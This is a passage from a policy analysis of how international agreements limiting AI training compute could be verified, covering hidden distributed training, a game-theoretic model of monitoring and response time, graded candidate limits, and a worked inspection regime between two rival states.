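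Small runs of this kind already work. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using up to 14 servers at a time on three continents. The run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, six times the draft treaty's threshold for monitoring. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that leading AI companies and smaller groups are still publishing more efficient methods.

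MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) uses a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to larger networks than anyone has tried. The results led MIRI to add the memory limit to its draft treaty. The limit helps with older chips. The 80-gigabyte version of the A100 has as much memory as an H100 but about a third of the speed, so the speed limit alone would allow 50 of them at one undeclared site, and the memory limit reduces that to 16. MIRI calculates that adding the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and forces the evader to use five times as many nodes.

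MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such a network would stay secret. It would need tens of thousands of nodes, each visited by technicians who could report it. The evader would also have to keep that many chips out of the initial declarations. Inspectors who examined one node might find traces of the others, although the evader could disguise the traffic. MIRI's published summary doesn't quantify the chance of detection or how much slower the training would be.

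The argument is convincing for a frontier-scale run but weaker for a run that only just exceeds the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40 percent utilization, a one-year run would need about this many nodes of 16 H100s:

| Size of run | Nodes, with no loss of speed | Nodes, if slow connections halve the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 | 10 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 50 | 100 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 500 | 1,000 |
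| 10²⁷ FLOP | 5,000 | 10,000 |

Suppose two people at each node know its purpose, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of exposing the network in a given year. A network of 10,000 nodes would almost certainly be exposed within the year, but a ten-node network would have a 2 percent chance of exposure. At the much lower rate estimated from the Soviet biological weapons program, even the large network would have only about a 6 percent chance. Ten nodes would cost around $5 million and could fit in ten offices.

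Barnett suggests lowering the size limit for undeclared clusters, having internet providers look for suspicious data transfers, or giving the job to intelligence agencies. He acknowledges that a lower limit would make monitoring more intrusive and that a skilled adversary might fool the providers.

### Less time to respond

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how the time to respond to a violation shrinks when two countries pause AI development but keep installing chips.

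One country leads the other by six months. If the follower cheats, it advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes about 11 percent of the remaining gap each month, so it helps less as the gap narrows, and the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. The leader can stay ahead if it discovers the cheating and restarts within that time.

During the pause, both countries' computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes that four times the computing power makes research twice as fast. A follower that begins cheating later therefore needs less time to catch up, even though the gap in capability hasn't changed.

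Gan then asks whether monitoring can deter cheating at a price both countries would accept. In his example, keeping the pause is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, cheating without a response is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. If *m* is the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce against a cheater, the chance of catching the cheater within *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if:

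**m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ w ≈ 0.383 ÷ w**

Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing and loses 27 × *m* to monitoring, so it will accept an *m* of at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the response time is at least 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Time to respond | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Would both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
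| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this period to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost prevents an agreement from starting. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the period falls to 10.9 months. A two-month delay in restarting has the same effect.

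Rivals have less time when their computing power is more equal. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring such a follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for at the baseline cost. This is discouraging for an agreement between the United States and China if their computing power becomes more equal.

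These dates depend on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose as illustrations, so they aren't forecasts. He also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, although in his simulation a leader that waits out the full 36-month pause is overtaken and still reaches the most advanced level first.

In the model, deterrence at the start of the pause also requires only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater in time. A government that wanted a 95 percent chance would need about eight times as much monitoring, which would cost more than four times what it gains from cooperating.

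In another respect, the example overstates how quickly a small hidden site could catch up, because it assumes the cheating country uses its full research capacity. Gan also gives a simpler formula that ignores growth in computing power. With his baseline values, the catch-up time is about 16 months, but it would be about 36 months if the cheater had only 1 percent of its usual research computing power.

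### Can the parties keep up?

Lowering the limit on a schedule that matches algorithmic progress would keep it covering the same capabilities. Suppose the first limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, which about 8,000 H100s could reach in a year. After two years, the verifier would have to look for sites with about 900 H100s if algorithms improved 3× a year, or 80 if they improved 10×. Barnett warns that limits on computing power would probably stop working if one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. If training one initially required 100,000 H100s, reaching that point would take about 11 years at 3× a year, or five and a half at 10×.

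The parties also don't know which schedule to choose. If progress is 3× a year, the limit should be nine times lower after two years, but at 60× a year it should be 3,600 times lower. The parties would do better to agree on a modest automatic reduction and let a technical body speed it up when tests show faster progress. Those tests would miss improvements that a secret project kept to itself, so the first limit should include a margin. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly concludes that the amount of monitored computing power must either start large or grow.

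If a limit on chip production kept both countries from adding computing power during the pause, the response time in Gan's model would stop shrinking. Inspectors should also be able to verify a production limit for longer than they can rely on searches for hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors can track each new chip, however small the forbidden cluster becomes, and that a secret chip factory would be easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

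A production limit would leave existing chips in place, though. If algorithms improved 3× a year, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would be as useful after two years as 90,000 are today, with no new hardware. The limit would also restrict supply for hospitals, businesses and other ordinary users. As a milder step that governments could take earlier, Barnett proposes discouraging direct sales to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead. The chips would then stay in large data centers that inspectors can find.

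**Limiting research** is the only option that acts directly on the algorithms. If progress slowed from 3× to 1.5× a year, a tenfold reduction in the compute needed for a given capability would take 5.7 years instead of 2.1. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. But such limits are hard to verify, especially for small experiments.

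A ban on new algorithms might also miss much of the progress. Epoch AI thinks better training data may explain many of the gains that researchers attribute to algorithms. If so, the restrictions would have to cover companies that prepare data and the use of large models to train smaller ones.

Drafters can work backwards from the period they want an agreement to last:

**fastest tolerable yearly progress = (chips needed today ÷ smallest site the verifier can find)^(1 ÷ years)**

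If a verifier can find sites with at least 10,000 H100s, a limit on a capability that needs 100,000 H100s today will stay checkable for five years only if the number needed falls by no more than about 1.6× a year. For a capability that needs a million today, the number can fall by up to 2.5× a year. If it falls by 3× a year, a five-year limit would work only for capabilities that need at least 2.4 million H100s today, and the largest known data center has the equivalent of 1.5 million.

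## Match each kind of limit to the evidence that can support it

A verifier who can't find small hidden sites can still check some limits well, because they apply to very large buildings or to equipment that inspectors can seal and watch. Checking other limits requires knowing what every chip in a country computes. The table grades ten candidate limits, roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

The grades are judgments. They assume that each side admits inspectors to its declared sites, that a government that cheats does so carefully, and that the verifier uses only existing tools. High confidence means that the verifier would probably discover a significant violation in time to respond. Low confidence means that a careful cheater would probably get away with it.

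| Limit | Deciding evidence | Largest violation likely to escape | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown of named sites | Meters, seals and cameras | A few dozen chips, or real chips swapped for dummies before sealing | Very high |
| Freeze on new sites above 100 MW | Satellite images of construction, cooling and substations | A site of about 140 MW that the owner presents as 100 MW | High |
| Cap on declared chips | Random counts and working tests on site | About 1 percent of the chips at the sites visited | High for those sites, low for the country as a whole |
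| Cap on chip production | Inspectors in fabrication and packaging plants, and memory deliveries | About 1 percent of yearly output, plus chips that owners assemble from old memory stocks | High with inspectors in the plants, moderate without |
| Ban on runs above 10²⁷ FLOP | The search for very large hidden sites, and meters and logs at declared ones | A run disguised as inference at a large declared site | Moderate |
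| Notice of runs above 10²⁶ FLOP | The same as for a ban | An unannounced run that the operator logs as inference | Moderate to low |
| Limits on use | Meters, logs and resident inspectors | Answers generated at one site to train a model at another | Low, or moderate if operators remove the fast links |
| Ban on runs above 10²⁵ FLOP | The search for hidden sites of 1,000 to 10,000 H100s | A run at 13 times the limit | Low |
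| Ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | Informants and chip tracing | A run at 130 times the limit | Very low |
| Ban on undeclared clusters above 16 H100s | Informants and chip tracing | Several thousand H100s in an ordinary building | Very low for existing chips, moderate for new ones |

Shutdown gets the best grade because inspectors have little to interpret. If a sealed rack draws power, somebody has broken the rule. The owner's best chance to cheat is before the seals are attached, so inspectors should first switch on a random sample of servers to check that the chips are real.

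The grade for the freeze depends on its high threshold. Given the error in Epoch AI's power estimates, an owner might pass off a 140-megawatt site as a legal one. Hiding such a site completely would be much harder than hiding 10 megawatts in a smelter's electricity bill. A freeze also needs a cap on chips, since owners can still upgrade the buildings they have.

### How far a hidden site could exceed a ban

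A single H100 at 40 percent utilization would pass the draft treaty's 10²² threshold for monitored runs in about ten months. The next table compares the three bans with what larger hidden stocks could do in a year.

| Hidden H100s | FLOP in a year | Share of 10²⁷ | Multiple of 10²⁵ | Multiple of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 percent | 1.3 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 13 percent | 13 | 130 |
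| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 130 percent | 130 | 1,300 |

A careful government could probably hide a site with 10,000 H100s. Using 8-bit numbers at 50 percent utilization, that site would reach about a third of 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, which is many times the limits set by the two lower bans but well below the highest. The highest ban therefore leaves a margin for sites the verifier misses, but the margin doesn't cover every case. The covert project in the *AI 2040* scenario, with 500,000 H100-equivalents, would need about two months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Better algorithms will also make a run below 10²⁷ FLOP more dangerous each year.

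All three bans face the same problem at declared sites, where an operator could log a training run as inference. A higher threshold helps here too, because a run of 10²⁷ FLOP occupies 100,000 H100s for 290 days. That leaves many chances for auditors, employees or power meters to detect it, although a well-disguised run could still go undetected by the meters.

### What the main proposals do about the weak grades

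*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack and colleagues, also grades possible agreements by whether states could verify them today and whether they could after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources toward a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
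| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centers compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The proposal for turning the "no" for data centers into a "yes" is to install narrow-purpose verification devices in them and build one facility that both sides have checked and trust. That facility would test claims about AI systems without revealing the underlying data.

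This is consistent with the high grade for a freeze on construction. Harack and colleagues think that states can already learn the broad outline of a rival's investment in chips and power without its help, and verifying a freeze requires only that. Verifying a ban on training runs requires details of the rival's computations, which a state can't reliably learn without the rival's help.

They also make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. One that matters a lot for the 10²⁷ ban is that developers will be able to spread training over many distant sites with very little loss of efficiency. If so, ten hidden sites with 10,000 H100s each could together reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about ten months, and the ban's grade should be low rather than moderate. Someone who expects distributed training to remain slow can trust the ban more.

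Scher and colleagues avoid relying on weak evidence about use. Their draft treaty would consolidate chips and shut down those that inspectors can't check, which moves an operator who can't demonstrate an allowed use from one of the lowest rows in the table to the highest. They admit that the treaty would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets through inspections. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction intolerable.

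Consolidation helps only with chips that inspectors have found. The draft treaty's bans on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and on undeclared clusters above 16 H100s still depend on finding the rest, and these two limits are the hardest in the table to check. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically enough to prevent superintelligence if states implemented it today. That could be true even if a determined state could break the 10²⁴ limit, because a superintelligence may require far more than 10²⁴ FLOP. But the low thresholds would then be a safety margin rather than limits that inspectors could verify.

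Plan A puts the simpler measures first. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them to licensed data centers that both sides can audit. The two countries could do much of this with auditors, inspectors and sales records. Technology to monitor what the chips compute would take one to two years to prepare. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the initial monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and might add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. If these estimates are right, money won't be the main obstacle.

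The two countries would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities together. This reduces the danger from hidden chips, because a covert project has to outpace legal projects that keep improving. It also requires the most from the verifier, who must check capabilities and research as well as hardware. Larsen, one of the plan's authors, suggests developing a version that mainly limits compute instead of algorithms, and says it would be easier to enforce. The authors give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

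An article in War on the Rocks considers an agreement under which each side would announce any training run above an agreed size and let the other side monitor it, but neither would have to stop training. Each government would have warning of what its rival is training, which makes it less likely to panic or start an expensive emergency program. The article describes this as a weaker bargain than a cap, and as most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last.

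A requirement to announce large runs is easier to accept than a ban, but it isn't much easier to verify. To show that a rival has announced all its large runs, a verifier has to look for unannounced ones, which takes the same chip inventories, meters and logs as verifying a ban. In the article's version, operators keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat compares them with the inventories. A company has less reason to hide a run under this rule than under a ban, because the run is legal, although a government might still want to conceal a military project.

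### A minimum regime for two rival states

The grades suggest an agreement that relies on buildings, chips and production, and that treats training runs more cautiously. The example below follows one from start to finish. Its numbers are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy:

- State A has 4 million H100s at 40 sites, and State B has about 800,000 at 20 sites.
- Neither trusts the other, and each inspects the other directly.
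- Trade records give B's total stock with a standard error of 15,000 chips, or just under 2 percent.
- Foreign suppliers and chip manufacturers cooperate.

Under the rule, neither state may build a data center above 100 megawatts or add power to a site that is already larger. Neither may hold more computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, than it declares at the start. Every new accelerator must go to a declared site, and each state must give 30 days' notice of any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

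The agreement leaves out the 16-chip threshold and the bans on training runs above 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Either state could break these limits without much risk, and a rule that each side expects the other to break would damage confidence in the other rules. An unannounced training run leads to consultations rather than automatically counting as a breach, because the power data used to detect runs can also produce false alarms.

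Each state declares the location, power supply, network links and chips of every site with more than 10,000 H100s. It also declares a national total of chips, including those at smaller sites and in storage. The large sites come first, as Scher and colleagues propose.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Construction above the limit stops. Chip, memory and packaging companies preserve their records. Each state photographs the other's known sites. |
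| 10 | Both states declare their sites above 100,000 H100s. |
| 40 | Both declare their remaining sites above 10,000 H100s, and their national totals. |
| 40 to 60 | Each compares the other's total with trade records. Owners can declare smuggled chips without penalty. |
| 60 to 90 | Inspectors make the first visits, and install seals and power meters. |
| 90 | The states update their declarations and list whatever they still can't explain. |

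Suppose B declares 800,000 chips on day 40, while the trade records suggest it should have 850,000. By day 60, owners in B have used the amnesty to declare another 30,000. That leaves 20,000 unexplained. Two standard errors add 30,000, so A can't rule out that B is hiding as many as 50,000 chips.

This number is worrying, but A can work out what the chips could do. At 40 percent utilization, 50,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, which is too little to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. They could complete it within a year using 8-bit numbers at 50 percent utilization. A single building housing them all would need about 50 megawatts. A therefore knows what size of site to look for and roughly how long it has to find it.

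B has a harder job because A, the larger state, can hide more chips within the same percentage error. If the records of A's chips are equally accurate in percentage terms, their standard error is 75,000 chips. Even if A's account balances perfectly, B can't rule out a hidden stock of 150,000, so it might reasonably ask for additional access to A's suppliers.

New START gave both sides the same quota of inspections. Here, an equal quota of 18 visits a year would let A reach 90 percent of B's sites but B only 45 percent of A's. The two states therefore agree that each may visit 90 percent of the other's declared sites in a year, which gives A 18 visits and B 36. Inspectors visit about a quarter of the sites in the first 90 days.

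The inspectors choose each site at random and check 299 servers there. If B had replaced 1 percent of the servers at one site with dummies, A would have about a 24 percent chance of discovering it by day 90 and an 86 percent chance by the end of a year, assuming inspectors visited no site twice. Inspectors should also make a few extra visits to sites they have already seen. Otherwise the host could safely move chips out of a site as soon as the inspectors had left.

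If each visit takes four people eight working days, the 54 visits would require about nine full-time inspectors. Even at three times that effort, the two states would need fewer than 30. Analysts, technicians and translators would add to the total, but the cost of the staff would be trivial compared with the value of the chips.

On day 130, A's analysts notice ten new air-cooled chillers beside a cold-storage depot in B. The chillers could cool about 10,000 H100s, but B hasn't declared a data center there. In the national search described earlier, only about one in 20 buildings left after the second look was a real hidden site, so A asks B about the chillers before making any accusation.

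1. On day 130, A sends B the coordinates and asks what the chillers are for. Its satellites start watching the roads around the depot.
2. By day 132, B has to answer with documents. It says the depot has expanded, and provides utility records that show a steady load of 12 megawatts. Cold storage also runs day and night, so this settles very little. A's images show far fewer trucks than it would expect at a depot of that size.
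3. On day 133, A requests a visit. B has 12 hours to let inspectors watch the exits and 24 to let them inside.
4. On day 134, the inspectors follow the power cables to the equipment that uses the 12 megawatts. B may cover the stored goods and its paperwork, but it may not hide where the cables go.

At 12 megawatts, the building could run about 12,000 H100s, which would perform roughly 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in those four days. Under a ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, B could have started and finished an illegal run while the two sides were still exchanging letters. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP with the same chips would take more than six years. A high limit therefore gives the parties time to ask questions before a run could exceed it, as long as the chips haven't already been running for years.

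The agreement also has to specify what happens next. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, objects that the plan lacks actual decision procedures. The article in War on the Rocks similarly wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences are. For this example, the responses might be:

| What the inspectors find | Response |
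|---|---|
| Refrigeration equipment | Both states close the case, and A uses the images to improve its search. |
| Fewer than 10,000 accelerators, already in B's national total | No breach, because small sites don't have to be listed separately. |
| Fewer than 10,000 accelerators, missing from the total | B corrects its declaration, and A gets extra visits. |
| 10,000 accelerators or more | A significant breach. B cuts the power, inspectors seal the racks, and A may suspend the cap on its own chips if B doesn't resolve the matter within 30 days. |
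| A locked door, or an empty hall with a 12-megawatt supply | The same as a significant breach, unless B can explain it within 30 days. |

The last row will be the most controversial, because B may be refusing entry to protect a secret military laboratory that has nothing to do with AI. But if refusing had no consequences, every cheater would refuse. The 30 days give B time to offer other evidence, such as a meter on the power cable or a visit with most of the rooms hidden from view.

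### False assurance and the better cheater

Critics could accept all of this and still argue that the agreement would be worse than having none. In their view, inspectors would spend years confirming that the declared chips were in the right racks, and political leaders would conclude that their rival was complying while it trained its most important models elsewhere. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that checking only aggregates, such as total training FLOP, isn't enough to guard against covert development. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research adds that monitoring large data centers gives would-be cheaters an incentive to spread their training over many small ones.

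The IAEA's failure in Iraq shows that the risk of a false finding of compliance is real. How serious it is depends on what a government gives up because it trusts the findings. If A stops construction above 100 megawatts and later discovers that B has cheated, it can't make up the lost capacity quickly. But A still has 4 million working chips, which it can put to other uses within days. An agreement that required A to destroy or dismantle most of them would leave it much more exposed.

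Keeping the chips is also risky. Larsen cites Tom Davidson's criticism that compute a treaty holds back from AI research is like dry tinder. If the treaty collapsed, both sides could redirect it all at once and race faster than before. Under Plan A, the parties would try to prevent this by destroying the data centers built since the deal if it breaks down. Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of Plan A, says in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox that the aim is to return to the situation before the deal. It is hard to see how the parties would enforce that, because each would have to destroy valuable equipment when it trusted the other least. A freeze avoids most of the problem by preventing the new capacity from being built.

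The second half of the objection is that a crude regime rewards whichever state is better at hiding things. Suppose that cheating brings a gain if it escapes detection, and a penalty if it doesn't. It fails to pay on average if:

**penalty ÷ gain > chance of escape ÷ (1 − chance of escape)**

The earlier estimates gave a hidden site of 10,000 H100s a 69 percent chance of escaping detection with a careful host, and a 35 percent chance on average across careful and careless hosts. To deter cheating, the penalty has to be at least 2.2 times the gain in the first case, but only about half the gain in the second. If a closed state resembles the careful host and an open one resembles the average, the same penalty could deter the open state but not the closed one.

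The states could compensate with more inspections of the closed state, but that state would have little reason to accept unequal treatment. A more promising approach is to choose limits that a state would gain little by breaking. Supporters of a crude regime make essentially this argument. They claim that a violation large enough to change the balance of power would be slow and that the cheater would risk discovery the whole time, without claiming that the regime would catch every violation.

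An estimate from Larsen's team helps test this. Their best guess is that cutting the compute available for AI research to a tenth would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research, about six times slower (80 percent interval 3.5 to 8). In the example, B could be hiding 50,000 chips, an eightieth of A's 4 million. If the same relationship held over the whole range, which is a large assumption, a project limited to those chips would advance about 30 times more slowly than one with all of A's. Using the ends of the interval gives 11 to 52 times.

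On those numbers, the reply works well against a covert race to build the world's most capable model, but badly against a state that starts from a model somebody else has trained. The draft treaty limits further training of a finished model to 10²³ FLOP, which a state with 10,000 hidden H100s could perform in about seven hours. It might use that training to adapt an openly available or stolen model for cyberattacks or weapons research. Almost no regime based on counting chips could prevent that, so the parties shouldn't present one as a defense against it. They would also have to protect their most capable models from theft.

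False assurance depends partly on how the verifier reports its findings. If it says only that "State B is in compliance," people may forget about the chips it could have missed. It would be more accurate to report that the inspectors found no breach but that the accounts could conceal up to 50,000 H100s, and to explain what those chips could do in a year. Both governments should also keep using their own satellites and informants.

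### How each side's lead changes the answer

The size of the lead affects both the evidence a state needs and whether its rival would sign. A state that is far ahead can tolerate weaker monitoring, because a small hidden project would take longer to catch up, leaving more time to respond. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, which suggests that the margin is small in practice. In Gan's model, the time to respond shrinks as the two sides' computing power becomes more equal.

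A would be comfortable with the minimum regime because it would keep almost five times as many chips as B, and B would probably reject the regime for the same reason. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual agreement. Astral Codex Ten is more optimistic about China's interest in Plan A, because the plan offers a country that is currently behind an enforced tie. The two views are compatible, since China could welcome a tie and still refuse a deal that keeps it behind.

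The parties could make the example more acceptable by letting B grow. Suppose B may add 1.2 million chips over three years while A adds none, and inspectors follow the new chips from the factory to a declared site. If the inspectors lost track of 1 percent, that would be 12,000 chips, fewer than the 50,000 that A already can't rule out. The new chips would therefore be a smaller verification problem than the chips that existed before the agreement. The difficulty for A is strategic, because it would give up much of its advantage and have less time to respond if B later cheated.

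A leader that expects its advantage to be decisive may not want any agreement, because even advance notice would weaken that advantage, as the article in War on the Rocks points out. A deal is most likely when the two sides are fairly close and neither is confident of pulling away. But close rivals have the least time to react, so they need faster detection than a leader that is far ahead would.

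For close rivals, a complete halt is also riskier than a slow, monitored advance. Under a halt, a covert project only has to reach a fixed level of capability, and even 10,000 chips might eventually be enough with better algorithms. A monitored advance would make it catch up with legal projects that keep improving and have far more chips. This is a good argument for Plan A's rising ceiling if the legal projects are safe. Scher and colleagues doubt they would be, so they prefer a halt even though it is more vulnerable to hidden sites.
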